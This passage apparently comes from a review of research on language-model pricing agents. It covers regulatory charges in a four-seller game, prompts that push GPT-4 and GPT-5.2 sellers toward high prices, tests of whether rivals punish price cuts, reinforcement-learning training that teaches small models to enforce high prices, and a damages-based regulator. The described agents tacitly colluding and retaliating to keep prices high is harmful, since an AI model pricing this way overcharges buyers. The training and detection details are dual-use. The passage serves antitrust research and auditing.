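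The published payoffs for a lone aggressor support the same conclusion. If the other three sellers chose A, a seller who chose B earned 20 points after the charge, compared with 10 for choosing A. The charge was 5 points, and it would have had to exceed 15 to make A the better choice.

GPT-4o mini would have saved roughly 3 points a round, or more, by switching from A to B, assuming the others did not react. Under the charge, an A choice lost about 5.7 points on average. DeepSeek and Gemini were already choosing B in a typical round, so GPT-4o mini would have been the third aggressor. B earned about 2 points in the baseline phase, when three or four sellers were nearly always aggressive, so after the charge GPT-4o mini would have lost about 3 points at worst. The advantage of about 10 points does not exactly measure the gain from switching, because another aggressor would have lowered the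 payoff from B for everyone, including GPT-4o mini.

DeepSeek and Gemini benefited because the other two models competed less hard. Stanomir and colleagues write that DeepSeek and Gemini managed to mitigate regulatory costs, but both paid the charge in more than four rounds out of five. Gemini, the most aggressive seller, paid an average of 4.2 points a round in charges. Its earnings before charges rose from 2.1 points a round at baseline to 7.4, so a penalty meant to discourage aggression still left it better off than at baseline.

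Fear of retaliation in later rounds does not explain GPT-4o mini's one-sided cooperation. If all four sellers used the grim trigger, the charge would lower the critical discount factor from a little over 0.6 to a little over 0.4. The exact values depend on the unpublished payoff when everyone is aggressive, which cannot be much above 2. But GPT-4o mini was not playing the grim trigger, since it chose A in 91 percent of rounds although DeepSeek and Gemini defected in more than 80 percent. Gemini chose A in only 31 of the 200 rounds, so all four models could not have chosen it together more often than that.

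### Why two models may have switched

GPT-4o mini and Claude may have treated the charge as a sign that B was forbidden, while Gemini and DeepSeek treated it as the price of choosing B. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) found a similar division in a test of rule-following outside pricing games. Twelve models acted as purchasing assistants for a company. A state regulation required suppliers to hold an environmental certificate for large purchases, and suppliers with the certificate cost nearly twice as much as those without it.

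The test included DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Both complied in every trial when the prompt stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no penalty. Okamoto and colleagues then added an unlikely audit and a fine of $2,400, so that breaking the rule cost less on average than following it. Compliance fell to 34 percent for Gemini and 88 percent for DeepSeek. With a likely audit and a fine of $7,200, Gemini again complied in every trial. Each combination had at most 25 trials, so small differences could be due to chance, but Gemini's drop of 66 percentage points is far too large for chance to explain.

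DeepSeek's response depended more on the wording. When the prompt described the regulation neutrally rather than as a command, adding the small fine cut DeepSeek's compliance from 71 to 20 percent. Stanomir and colleagues also used neutral language, and B was still more profitable after their charge. The behaviour of DeepSeek and Gemini in the market therefore resembles their behaviour as purchasing assistants. Other models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, complied whether or not the prompt mentioned a small fine. The test did not include GPT-4o mini or Claude, so it shows only that models differ in this way.

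GPT-4o mini chose A only twice in 300 baseline rounds, so something about the last phase changed its behaviour. 404 Media's *Gemini Is Strict and Punitive While ChatGPT Is Catastrophically Cooperative, Researchers Say* describes earlier tournaments in which OpenAI's models kept returning to cooperation, but a general tendency to cooperate would not be enough to explain GPT-4o mini's choices.

The models may have been responding to their ranking as well as to the charge. When regulation began, their total scores from the first three phases were 1,631 for GPT-4o mini, 1,174 for Claude, 184 for DeepSeek and 129 for Gemini. Their cooperation rates in the last phase follow the same order, at 91, 66, 17 and 15.5 percent. The two models with a large lead played cautiously and the two far behind played aggressively, as competitors in a tournament might do even without a charge.

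If the feedback ranked models by total points, it may also have obscured the points lost by cooperating. At the average rates for the phase, GPT-4o mini, which finished the run last, would have stayed in first place until about round 178 of 200 while losing nearly five points a round.

The matching order may be a coincidence, since four models can be ordered in only 24 ways. The pattern also did not hold earlier. When the conformity phase began, GPT-4o mini and Gemini were nearly tied in first and second place, yet one hardly cooperated and the other cooperated in 42 percent of rounds. Still, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the charge from the effect of being ahead or behind when it was introduced. The paper does not report the models' stated reasons for their choices, which might have helped separate the two.

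### The claim that regulation broke a cartel

Stanomir and colleagues conclude that pricing algorithms left alone in a concentrated market "will naturally converge on tacit collusion" and that strict, punitive regulation can easily disrupt it. Under their definitions, a cartel would be sellers choosing A together. In the baseline phase, the four models chose A in only 90 of 1,200 decisions (7.5 percent), and all four could have chosen it together in at most one round, so there was no cartel for regulation to disrupt. The paper's own results section describes the baseline as a highly competitive market.

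The regulation phase also penalized price cutting, which is the opposite of what a cartel does. In that phase, the models chose A in 379 of 800 decisions, or 47 percent. If A stands for collusion, collusion was about six times as common under regulation as without it. Theory predicts that a charge on price cutting will push sellers in this direction, but the size of this charge does not explain why two of the models moved so far.

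The conclusion makes more sense if "compliance" means avoiding whatever the regulator penalizes, as GPT-4o mini and Claude did. The charge might also represent a law against selling below cost, although it applied to every B choice, with no test of whether a price was below cost. On that reading, a rule against aggressive pricing led two of four sellers to compete less, which is a reason for buyers to worry about the rule.

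The game has no prices or demand, so a cooperation rate of 47 percent does not translate into a particular price increase or loss to buyers. DeepSeek and Gemini were still aggressive in most rounds. If the four products were identical, customers could have bought from those two, and the restraint of GPT-4o mini and Claude might not have raised the price anyone paid.

In the regulation phase, the two most aggressive models made money after paying their fines, while the two that adapted lost money. This result does not support Stanomir and colleagues' warning to managers that very aggressive pricing models are "extremely vulnerable to catastrophic losses due to regulatory fines", nor does it show that compliance is profitable. Auditing pricing software may still be wise for other reasons.

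An experiment on whether regulation can break a cartel would have to start with sellers who are already keeping prices high and then penalize them for doing so. In this game, that would mean charging sellers when several of them chose A together.

### One run in a fixed order

Stanomir and colleagues report a single run of 1,000 rounds. The feedback each model received depended on earlier choices, so the rounds are not independent tests. An unusual sequence early in a phase could have influenced everything after it.

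In other simulations, too, results can vary between runs of the same model. In *Business Arena* (2026), each model ran businesses in a simulated marketplace ten times. Differences between models accounted for 64.8 percent of the variation in scores, and differences between runs of the same model accounted for the other 35.2 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average but finished one run with less money than it started with.

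*MANGO Arena* (2026) reports even larger swings in a simulated supply chain. The researchers repeated games with the same prompts, settings and random seeds, and measured how strongly each firm amplified fluctuations in orders. For a factory run by a model called Luna, amplification was 6.9 in one game and 113.4 in the repeat. A disruption to the supply chain appeared to multiply the factory's amplification by about six in the second set of games, but made almost no difference in the first.

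Small early differences probably grow more in a supply chain than in a choice between A and B, so these figures do not provide a margin of error for the Bucharest experiment. GPT-4o mini's jump from 3.5 percent cooperation in the conformity phase to 91 percent under regulation would be hard to attribute to random variation within a phase. Smaller differences, such as DeepSeek's decline from 28 to 17 percent and the narrow gap between DeepSeek and Gemini, could disappear in a second run.

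More runs are feasible in this kind of research. *EconEvals* (2025) tested pricing by two sellers with 21 runs for each of six models. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 30 runs per condition. It also varies how the prompt describes the game and whether past rounds appear as a table or as a story, to check whether a result holds when the prompt changes but the payoffs don't. Stanomir and colleagues used one prompt, so their results might depend on details such as the wording of the charge.

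Regulation always came last, after a phase that rewarded matching the majority, so repeating the same sequence of phases would not solve the problem of order. The charge began just as the reward for conformity ended, and the models carried over their scores and possibly their habits. The right comparison would be a final phase of 200 rounds with the standard rewards and no charge, which the experiment did not include. The baseline is a poor substitute because it came first, with every model starting with a score of zero.

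The experiment used only one size of charge, so it cannot show how cooperation changes as the penalty grows. It would be useful to test charges of 1, 5, 10 and 20 points. A model that weighs the charge against the gain should change its behavior little at 1 point and much more at 20, which exceeds the 15 points that a lone aggressor gains. A model that treats any penalty as a prohibition might respond equally to all four.

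Every B choice was also certain to be detected. Stanomir and colleagues acknowledge this as a limit and note that real enforcement is often delayed and subject to appeal. But the paper's abstract describes the penalties as asymmetrically enforced, which does not match a deduction for every B choice. A model that keeps cooperating when the fine is certain might behave differently if the chance of being caught were only one in five, even with a fine five times as large.

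Readers can't check the payoffs from the article alone. It omits the value of λ, the payoff to a cooperator facing aggressors, the bankruptcy loss, the conformity rewards and the exact wording of the prompt, and refers readers to a supplementary spreadsheet and a GitHub repository for the data and code. The software may also have rounded the results of the printed formula or used a table of whole-number payoffs instead, because every model's average in the last two phases corresponds to a whole number of points over 200 rounds. An exponential formula would rarely produce that unless λ had a special value.

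## Price wars as the penalty that rivals impose

The rules of the Bucharest market imposed the five-point charge on every seller that chose the aggressive action. Most markets have no such charge, and the cost of undercutting depends on how rivals respond. In the standard market with two sellers, a single round of price war costs each seller about 11 in profit. That loss cancels the 7.5 gained from the best undercut if a seller values the next round's profit at least about two-thirds as much as the current round's.

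Two sellers may both keep their prices high because each expects the other to retaliate against a price cut, even if neither would. Fish and colleagues looked for this expectation, mainly in what their agents wrote. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) forced sellers to cut their prices and measured whether the rivals retaliated.

### Two prompts and the prices they led to

Fish and colleagues paired GPT-4 agents in the standard market for 300 rounds, with 21 runs for each of two prompts, P1 and P2. In both prompts, they told the agent to make long-run profit its top priority and to explore many pricing strategies. P1 added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 allowed "possibly risky or aggressive options" and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither prompt mentioned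 collusion or retaliation.

Over the last 50 rounds, agents with P2 charged 1.69 on average and earned 28.6 per round. Both are about halfway between the Nash benchmarks (1.47 and 22.3) and the monopoly benchmarks (1.92 and 33.7). Agents with P1 charged considerably more, in some runs above the monopoly price, and earned close to the monopoly profit.

The remark about lower prices in P2 gave the agents no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked fresh P1 agents whether undercutting a competitor usually sells more, the agents said yes 20 times out of 20. The two prompts therefore differed in emphasis, yet the difference in prices was far too large to be due to chance.

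In further runs, one seller had P1 and the other P2. The P1 seller charged more and earned less than its rival. It charged less than P1 sellers did when paired with each other, so it adjusted to its cheaper rival, but not enough to remove the rival's advantage. This does not show that undercutting raised the P2 seller's profit, because that seller might have earned even more by matching its rival's high price.

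Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the monopoly price as a lone seller. The August 2026 version of their study adds 21 runs with GPT-5.2, using P1 only, in which the average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.2. Two sellers both charging 1.79 would earn 32.5 each, so prices must have varied a good deal between sellers, rounds or runs. Prices also stayed above the Nash level when GPT-4 agents faced random changes in demand or sold products of unequal quality. But all of these markets were simple, and all the runs were the same length.

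### Price wars in the agents' plans

Fish and colleagues split the plans that agents wrote in the GPT-4 runs into 88,419 sentences, 239 of which contained the phrase "price war" or "pricing war". A sentence that mentions a price war might propose starting one rather than avoiding one, so the researchers sorted the sentences by meaning. They used a program that turns each sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar lists for sentences with similar meanings. They then checked whether each sentence was closer to examples like "Avoid a price war" or "Start a price war".

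The result was 221 sentences about avoiding price wars. Agents with P1 wrote about 133 of them (60 percent), although they wrote slightly less than half of all sentences. The prompt that produced higher prices also produced more concern about price wars. But only one sentence in 400 expressed that concern, so the count alone does little to explain why prices were high.

A broader analysis sorted all the sentences into 20 topics. Undercutting the competitor was the topic most typical of P2, and keeping prices within a profitable range was most typical of P1.

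Fish and colleagues also tried to weaken the threat of retaliation by making the agents less patient. A third prompt, P3, changed P2 to state that earlier profit is always better than later profit. In 12 runs, the average price was 1.685, almost the same as 1.689 under P2, and the plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars.

This result is consistent with the theory because P3 did not specify a discount factor. Even a seller with a discount factor of 0.95, far above this market's threshold of about 0.40, prefers earlier profit. An agent could therefore have followed the instruction fully and still had good reason to avoid a price war.

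### Planting a warning in a plan

To test whether the plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues used a method they call implantation. They returned a finished run to the start of an early round, with the same history of prices and profits. They replaced one agent's plan with a single sentence warning about price wars, erased that agent's insights file in case it contradicted the warning, and asked the agent for a price. They compared this price with the one the agent had set in the original run.

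The three planted sentences came from plans that P1 agents had written. One was "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war". The researchers planted each sentence in all 42 runs, for both agents and for each round from 2 to 13, which gave 3,024 comparisons. A warning raised the price by an average of 0.039, with an increase of 0.058 for P2 agents and 0.020 for P1 agents. Fish and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller under P1 because those agents were already inclined to avoid price wars.

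Erasing the insights might itself have raised prices, so the researchers repeated the procedure with four sentences that recommended undercutting. This time prices fell by 0.038. Both treatments erased the insights, so the difference of 0.077 between them must come from the planted text.

The experiment is less clear about which part of the text mattered. All three warnings also told the agent not to make drastic cuts or not to keep undercutting. An agent that followed this advice would charge more even if the mention of a price war had no effect. Giving the same advice without mentioning a price war would have been a useful control. The effect was also small compared with how far average prices under P2 were above the Nash price, which was 0.22. The method shows that plans influence prices, but it can't show how the rival would have reacted to a cut.

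### Following the rival's last price

For evidence of actual retaliation, Fish and colleagues examined how prices moved from round to round. They fitted the equation

$$p_{i,t} = a_i + b\,p_{i,t-1} + c\,p_{j,t-1} + e_{i,t}$$

where *p<sub>i,t</sub>* is a seller's price in round *t* and *p<sub>j,t−1</sub>* is its rival's price in the round before. The coefficient *b* measures how much a seller sticks to its own last price, and *c* measures how much it follows its rival. The term *a<sub>i</sub>* allows each seller in each run its own usual price level, and *e* is whatever the equation leaves unexplained.

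The estimate of *c* was 0.103 under P1 and 0.022 under P2, and the estimate of *b* was 0.484 under P1 and 0.280 under P2. If a rival charged 10 cents less, a P1 agent charged about one cent less in the next round, and the change faded over several rounds. Fish and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments, and as steeper under P1.

A response of this size would not deter a seller from cutting its price. If a seller permanently cuts its price by 10 cents from the monopoly level, its profit rises from 33.7 to 38.1 per round before the rival responds. With the P1 coefficients, the rival's price eventually settles about 2 cents lower, and the seller still earns 37.1 per round. The coefficients are averages over ordinary rounds, so the agents might have reacted more strongly to a large, sudden cut. Testing this would require forcing such a cut.

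### Forcing a price cut

Tran and Yu, both at the University of Massachusetts, measure how a rival responds to a price cut with what they call a paired deviation test. They pause a running market and make an exact copy of it, including each agent's history and notes. In the copy, they force one seller to cut its price for a single round, for example by 10 percent. Both markets then continue for several rounds, and the researchers compare the rival's prices in the two. If both sellers were charging 1.81 and the forced price is 1.63, a rival that charges 1.63 in the next round has matched the cut in full, which is a response of 1 per unit of the cut.

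Language models pick their words partly at random, so two copies could give different answers even without a price cut. The researchers gave both copies the same random numbers to prevent this. In a test without a cut, the two copies gave the same answer in 94 to 98 percent of calls for models run on the researchers' own computers, but in only 23 to 45 percent for models reached through OpenAI's service. This lower agreement makes the OpenAI results noisier but does not bias them in either direction.

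A rival may also lower its price without intending to punish. When a competitor cuts its price, a seller that cares only about the current round earns the most by lowering its own price somewhat. In the standard market, that seller's most profitable price falls from about 1.66 to 1.473 as the competitor's price falls from the monopoly to the Nash level, or by roughly 0.4 for each unit of the competitor's cut. Tran and Yu call this best-responding and calculate the exact figure for each test. They count a response as punishment only if it is clearly larger than the best response and the original cut does not increase profit for the seller that made it.

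The test correctly detected punishment in sellers that were known to punish. The researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to hold the monopoly price and answer any cut with a round at the Nash price. It lowered its price by 1.72 cents for each cent of a rival's cut. Q-learning agents like those of Calvano and colleagues lowered theirs by 1.30 cents. In both cases, the rival lost money by undercutting.

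The Q-learners reacted the same way to any departure from the usual prices, not only to undercutting. When the researchers forced one of them to raise its price, the rival lowered its own by 1.26 for each unit of the increase.

A visible price war also does not guarantee that undercutting is always unprofitable. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) examined 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same kind of market. After a forced cut, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and in 98 percent of pairs both sellers later returned to their earlier pattern of prices. Yet in 1,023 pairs, at least one seller could have gained by deviating in the best possible way against its partner. A single forced cut shows only whether that cut is profitable, and a seller may have better ways to exploit its rival.

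### Which prompted models retaliated

Tran and Yu applied the test to nine language models that had received instructions but no training in the game. Only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts.

Six of the others were open models that received Tran and Yu's own prompt. Several charged high prices, with price-based collusion indices from 0.26 to 2.02. To test whether strategy explained these prices, the researchers multiplied all amounts of money by ten. This changes only the market's units, so sellers that respond to its incentives should keep the same index. The index fell from 0.85 to −0.09 for Phi-4, a Microsoft model, and from 0.96 to 0.25 for Qwen3-32B. Their prices evidently depended on a tendency to choose certain numbers. Qwen3-32B followed price cuts somewhat more than a best-responding seller would, but it did nearly the same when its prompt included an instruction to ignore future profit,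 which removes the reason to punish a rival.

The remaining two, OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, used Fish and colleagues' template. They charged close to the Nash price and did not punish price cuts.

GPT-5.2 played eight sessions of 100 rounds with the same template and P1. It matched a rival's 10 percent price cut almost exactly, lowering its own price by an average of 1.01 for each unit of the cut, while a best-responding seller would lower its price by 0.37. When prompted to consider only the current round, GPT-5.2 charged the Nash price and lowered it by 0.45 for each unit of a rival's cut, which is about the best response.

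Of the 16 final plans, 9 had an explicit rule for matching a rival's price cut, such as "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)". The researchers took one session with high prices and changed only the sentence about the agent's goal, so that future profit no longer counted. The plan, including its matching rule, stayed in the prompt, but the response fell to 0.40 per unit. GPT-5.2 therefore followed the written rule only when future profit counted.

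A rival can deter a price cut by matching it, without starting a price war. At a shared price of 1.81, each seller earns 32.8. A seller that cuts to 1.63 for one round earns 36.7, or 3.9 more. If it then returns to 1.81 just as its rival drops to 1.63, it earns 22.9, which is 9.9 less than at the shared price. If it stays at 1.63, both sellers earn 28.3 in every later round. A shop's promise to match any competitor's price has a similar effect, because a competitor that cuts its price can attract extra customers only until the shop reacts.

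Despite this, high and profitable prices were uncommon. Two of the eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices, 1.81 and 1.87, where the sellers earned about one and a half times the Nash profit. In another session, both sellers settled far above the monopoly price and earned only 61 percent of the Nash profit. Two sessions settled at fairly low prices, one ended with the sellers charging very different prices, and two ended with prices still falling. Average profit was 1.14 times the Nash level, but eight sessions are too few to distinguish this from no gain. The willingness to match cuts thus did not bring the sellers to a high price in the first place, and theory does not imply that it must.

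There is weaker evidence that GPT-5.2's response made price cuts unprofitable than that it responded at all. Across all sessions, cutting the price lost the seller about half of one round's Nash profit, but the margin of error was larger than the loss. Tran and Yu retested the two cartel-like sessions, and the cuts lost money there too. But they lost about as much when the agents ignored the future and best-responded, because the seller that had cut also changed its own later prices. Tran and Yu therefore rely on the size of the response, and acknowledge that they chose these two sessions after seeing the results.

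The agents' writing was a poor guide to their behavior. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its replies. Qwen3-8B mentioned them in about 15 percent when the researchers let it reason before answering, but it did not retaliate. The same gap appeared in a separate trading game, where Qwen3-8B agents could message each other. Most messages proposed acting together, but none threatened a response to aggressive trading, and no agent responded when the researchers forced a rival to trade more aggressively.

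### Training sellers against a rival that retaliates

A firm might also train a model on the pricing task itself. Tran and Yu did this with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, using reinforcement learning. The model played many 16-round games, and training made the choices that earned more than average more likely. Each price was credited with the profit from its own round and with later profits, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per round, so the model could learn that a price cut affects later profits.

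Before training, the model charged far more than the monopoly price and earned very little. When it trained against a copy of itself, it learned to charge its cost plus 0.50, a price close to the Nash price, and it ignored the other seller. Neither copy cut its price systematically, so training gave the model no reason to react to cuts.

The researchers then trained the model against a program that plays tit-for-tat, charging whatever the model charged in the previous round. A price cut against this rival wins customers for one round, but the rival matches it in the next. The model learned to keep its price at the monopoly level. A version that received no credit for later profits learned to undercut until it reached the Nash price, so the first version kept its price high because of the later retaliation.

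Tran and Yu then had two copies of this trained model compete. Both charged 2.00, slightly more than the monopoly price, and earned 1.5 times the Nash profit. When the researchers forced one copy to cut its price by 10 percent, the other did nothing. The cut raised the first copy's total profit by 39 percent of one round's Nash profit. The result was the same in all three training runs.

Tran and Yu describe these sellers as deterred. They had learned not to cut prices because their training partner always retaliated, but they had not learned to retaliate themselves. The partner played tit-for-tat, which never cuts first, so the model never faced an unprovoked cut during training. When two such sellers compete, both charge high prices even though neither would retaliate against a cut, so a newcomer could undercut them without penalty.

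### Training sellers against a rival that cheats

To teach the model to retaliate, the researchers built a rival program that normally charges the monopoly price but, from the third round on, cuts its price by 10 to 25 percent about half the time. The rival stops cutting for ten rounds if the model responds to a cut with a price war, defined as a price at least 0.1 below both the Nash price and the rival's reduced price. That price is below 1.38, so the model gives up profit in the round when it retaliates, but over a 16-round game, a seller that retaliates this way earns about 5 percent more than one that only matches the cuts.

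In nine training runs, the model learned to copy the rival's last price and never learned to start a price war. Copying was immediately profitable because the rival, after cutting its price, usually returned to the monopoly price in the next round, which left the model with the lower price and most of the customers. The model was exploiting this pattern rather than discouraging the cuts.

Copying the rival's price still became a form of enforcement when the model played against itself. In seven of the nine runs, both players charged 2.00 and each fully matched a 10 percent cut by the other. The cut lost money in four of those runs, though only narrowly in two, and paid in the other three even though the rival matched it. In the remaining two runs, prices fell to cost or lower.

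The demand formula shows why matching sometimes fails as a penalty. At a shared price of 2.00, each seller earns 33.3. A seller that cuts to 1.80 earns 42.1, a gain of 8.8. If it returns to 2.00 while the rival copies its cut, it earns 23.7, a loss of 9.7. Two sellers that always copy each other then take turns charging the low price, and the gains and losses nearly cancel out. The test lasts nine rounds, and the seller that cut first comes out ahead because it has the low price in five of them. With unlimited rounds and a discount factor of 0.95, it loses slightly. Part of the difference between four and seven successes therefore depends on how many rounds are counted.

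Enforcement also worked only against large price cuts. Since 2.00 is above the monopoly price, both sellers can gain from a slightly lower price, and cuts of up to 5 percent were profitable even when the rival matched them. Cuts of 20 percent lost money. With only nine training runs, the true share of runs that produce enforcement could be from 14 to 79 percent. Nine runs with slightly larger Qwen models and a small Llama model produced three pairs that enforced high prices.

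### Why training missed the price war

A price war would have earned the model a good reward, but it almost never tried one. In each training run, it started a price war in response to between 5 and 23 of about 40,000 price cuts. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen choices that a model sometimes makes. Larger models don't seem to solve this problem, since none of the untrained models, with up to 32 billion parameters, answered more than 1.5 percent of cuts with a price war.

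Copying the rival's last price is much easier to discover than a price war because the prompt already contains that price but not the one a price war needs. When the researchers added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompt, most of the trained models copied the number instead of using it as a punishment, opening the game at exactly that price without any provocation.

Q-learning programs explore by trying every price, and 49 out of 50 learned to use price wars against the cheating rival, but they needed about 30 times as much experience as the language model had received. With a similar amount, only one in 50 learned to.

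Finally, the researchers replaced one in ten of the model's answers to a price cut with a price war and let it learn from the result. In all four training runs, the model then chose price wars by itself in 30 to 58 percent of its answers to cuts. But when copies of the model competed at a price of 2.00, only one of the four pairs answered a 10 percent cut with a price war. The other three had learned to start price wars mainly in situations like those in training, such as early in the game or after a cut from the monopoly price. A developer who trains a pricing agent to punish cuts may therefore get one that does so only in some circumstances.

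### High profits with and without enforcement

The table compares pairs of copies after each kind of training. One copy in each pair is forced to cut its price by 10 percent. The response is the other copy's price cut in the next round, divided by the forced cut. The last column is the forced cut's total effect on the profit of the copy that made it, as a share of one round's Nash profit.

| Model trained against | Price charged by both copies | Profit relative to Nash | Response to a cut | Effect of the cut on profit |
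|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −8% |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +39% |
| A cheating rival (first of nine runs) | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −18% |

The last two pairs have the same price and almost the same profit. An authority that saw only their prices and profits could not tell that one pair would collapse if a seller started undercutting and the other would resist. In the first row, the cut loses money without any retaliation, because a seller near the Nash price has nothing to gain from charging less. A loss after a cut therefore does not prove punishment either.

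Tran and Yu also put a seller trained against tit-for-tat in the same market as one trained against the cheating rival. Both charged 2.00. When the first seller cut its price, the second matched the cut, and the first lost money by it. When the second made the same cut, the first did not respond, and the cut was profitable. Both sellers benefited from the high price, but only the second was enforcing it.

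The method of Fish and colleagues, which measures how prices follow a rival's last price, would miss this difference. The trained sellers charge 2.00 in nearly every round, so there are almost no price changes for the equation to measure. An effective threat may never have to be carried out, in which case past prices contain no evidence of it.

The equation can also suggest punishment where none exists. Tran and Yu repeated the analysis with gpt-oss-20b, which they instructed to ignore future profit. The coefficient on the rival's last price was 0.21, about twice the 0.103 that Fish and colleagues found for GPT-4 with P1. Yet gpt-oss-20b charged close to the Nash price and followed forced cuts less than a best-responding seller would. GPT-5.2, which matched cuts in full, had almost the same coefficient, at 0.23, so a positive coefficient is compatible with punishment but is not evidence for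 it.

The criticism does not affect the implantation results, which concern the expectation of a price war and do not depend on this equation. The sellers trained against tit-for-tat show that a seller can avoid cutting prices without punishing a rival's cuts. GPT-4 may have kept its prices high partly because it warned in its plans of price wars that its rival would never have started. Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4, so whether it would have punished a cut is unknown.

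Their test also has limits. It forces a cut for only one round, so it could miss a seller that punishes only repeated cuts. GPT-5.2 was the only closed model they tested in the pricing market, and its sessions were a third as long as those of Fish and colleagues. They did not test leading models from other companies, and the models they trained had at most 4 billion parameters. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might learn forms of retaliation that these did not.

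## Damages that grow with overpricing in a two-seller market

Garra penalized high prices through a hidden regulator that deducts expected damages from profit, whereas a price war punishes the seller who undercuts. Under the prompt that had produced high prices, the average price fell from 1.73 to 1.51, close to the Nash price of 1.47. Garra also tested a written warning, which lowered prices less, and a third seller, which lowered them more.

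### Why damages and fixed fines differ

Garra's rule adapts a model from Harrington (2005), in *Optimal Cartel Pricing in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority*. A cartel sets a price each period and may be caught, in which case each member pays a fixed fine plus damages. The damages build up over time:

$$X_t = \beta X_{t-1} + \gamma\, x(P_t)$$

Here *x*(*P<sub>t</sub>*) is the harm done in the current period, usually the overcharge per unit times the units sold. γ is the multiple a court applies to damages; US law sets it at three, though firms often settle for less. The factor β is below 1 because old overcharges become harder to prove.

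Harrington assumes that buyers grow suspicious when prices change, so the cartel raises its price gradually and then holds it. Once the price is steady, a slightly different price hardly alters the chance of detection, so a fixed fine gives the cartel no reason to charge less. In the long run, the cartel charges the full monopoly price, as it would without antitrust law. A large enough fine can still stop firms from forming a cartel.

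Damages restrain the cartel's price because they rise with it. Suppose the two sellers in the standard market lower their shared price from 1.925 to 1.90. Each loses about 0.05 in profit, but the damages for that round, before trebling, fall by 0.50. With a 10 percent chance of detection and treble damages, the cut saves 0.15 in expected damages, about three times the lost profit. The cartel therefore settles below the monopoly price.

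Damages proportional to profit give sellers no reason to lower their price, because the price that maximises profit also maximises what is left after damages. In laboratory experiments by Engilbertsson and colleagues, where the monopoly price was 73.50, cartel members who agreed on a price chose 72.79 on average when fines depended on profit and 68.46 when they depended on the overcharge. The overcharge fine was the overcharge per unit multiplied by a fixed quantity. Ordinary damages, including Garra's, multiply the overcharge by the units actually sold. These damages discourage high prices less strongly because sales fall as the price rises.

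Harrington's result on fixed fines also depends on how detection works. If high prices make detection more likely, a fixed fine lowers prices too, because charging less reduces the chance of being fined. Garra's regulator responds mainly to the price level, and no treatment used a fixed fine, so the experiment cannot show that damages work better than fines. The 2005 model also leaves out the possibility that cartel members cheat. Harrington (2004), in *Cartel pricing dynamics in the presence of an antitrust authority*, found that antitrust penalties can make a cartel more stable and so allow higher prices.

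### DeepSeek-V3.1 as the seller

Garra used the same market, prompts and note files as Fish and colleagues but replaced GPT-4, which was too expensive, with DeepSeek-V3.1. The full set of experiments cost roughly $100.

As with GPT-4, agents told not to undermine profitability (P1) charged more than agents told that lower prices sell more (P2), but prices were lower overall than with GPT-4. Of 21 runs with P1, 16 ended above the Nash price and only one above the monopoly price. With P2, the average price was below the Nash price, so a seller could have earned more by charging more, and there was little overpricing for a penalty to correct.

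The 21 runs covered three currency scales. To save money, Garra tested the interventions at only one scale and compared them with the seven baseline runs per prompt at that scale. All seven P1 baseline runs there ended above the Nash price, compared with 9 of the 14 at the other scales. Garra found no statistically significant difference between scales, but the baseline may have been high by chance. If so, new runs would probably have produced lower prices even without an intervention.

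### A warning, a deduction and a new seller

The warning, which left profits unchanged, told agents that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained supracompetitive pricing might bring penalties.

For the damages treatment, Garra left the prompt alone and changed the profit figure that each agent saw:

$$\tilde{\pi}_{i,t} = \pi_{i,t} - \phi_t X_{i,t}$$

The first term is the seller's ordinary profit, φ is the probability of detection and *X* is the seller's accumulated damages. The damages follow Harrington's equation, with 90 percent of the old total carried over and 15 percent of the current overcharge added:

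$$X_{i,t} = 0.9\,X_{i,t-1} + 0.15\,\max(0,\; p_{i,t} - p^N)\,q_{i,t}$$

The probability of detection is zero for the first 24 rounds. After that it is

$$\phi_t = \min\{1,\; 0.02 + 0.8\max(0,\; \bar{z}_t - 0.2) + 0.5\,\Delta z_t\}$$

where *z̄* is the price-based collusion index averaged over the last 25 rounds and Δ*z* is any increase in the index since the previous round. The regulator thus ignores small or brief overcharges, apart from a 2 percent background risk, and reacts to sustained high prices and sudden increases. It subtracts the expected penalty every round instead of imposing a full fine at random.

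In the third treatment, a simple program joined the market as a seller. It drew a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 each round and did not react to the other sellers.

### One round under the damages rule

An agent in the damages treatment wrote in its notes that in round 168 it had charged 1.70 against its rival's 1.69 and earned 26.16. At those prices, the demand formula gives sales of 42.7 units and a profit of 29.89, which is 3.73 more than the agent recorded.

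The damages rule explains the gap. At 1.70, the agent overcharged by 0.227 per unit, or 9.7 in total. If prices had been near this level for some time, accumulated damages would have levelled off at 1.5 times that amount, or 14.5. The average price of 1.695 corresponds to an index of 0.49, so the probability of detection is 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.29, or about 0.25. The deduction should therefore be about 3.7.

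The same calculation shows what two sellers would earn by holding a shared price for a long time.

| Shared price | Profit before damages | Deduction | Profit shown to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (Nash) | 22.29 | 0.00 | 22.29 |
| 1.60 | 27.25 | 0.74 | 26.51 |
| 1.65 | 28.93 | 2.05 | 26.88 |
| 1.73 | 31.20 | 5.19 | 26.01 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 33.75 | 16.33 | 17.42 |

The penalty is severe at the monopoly price but mild at moderate prices. It meets the deterrence condition, exceeding the gain from collusion, only at prices above about 1.84. Two sellers who understood the rule and trusted each other would charge about 1.65, for an index of 0.39, and still earn a fifth more than at the Nash price. The agents' average price was well below that, at 1.51, so they did not behave like a well-informed cartel.

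### Prices under each intervention

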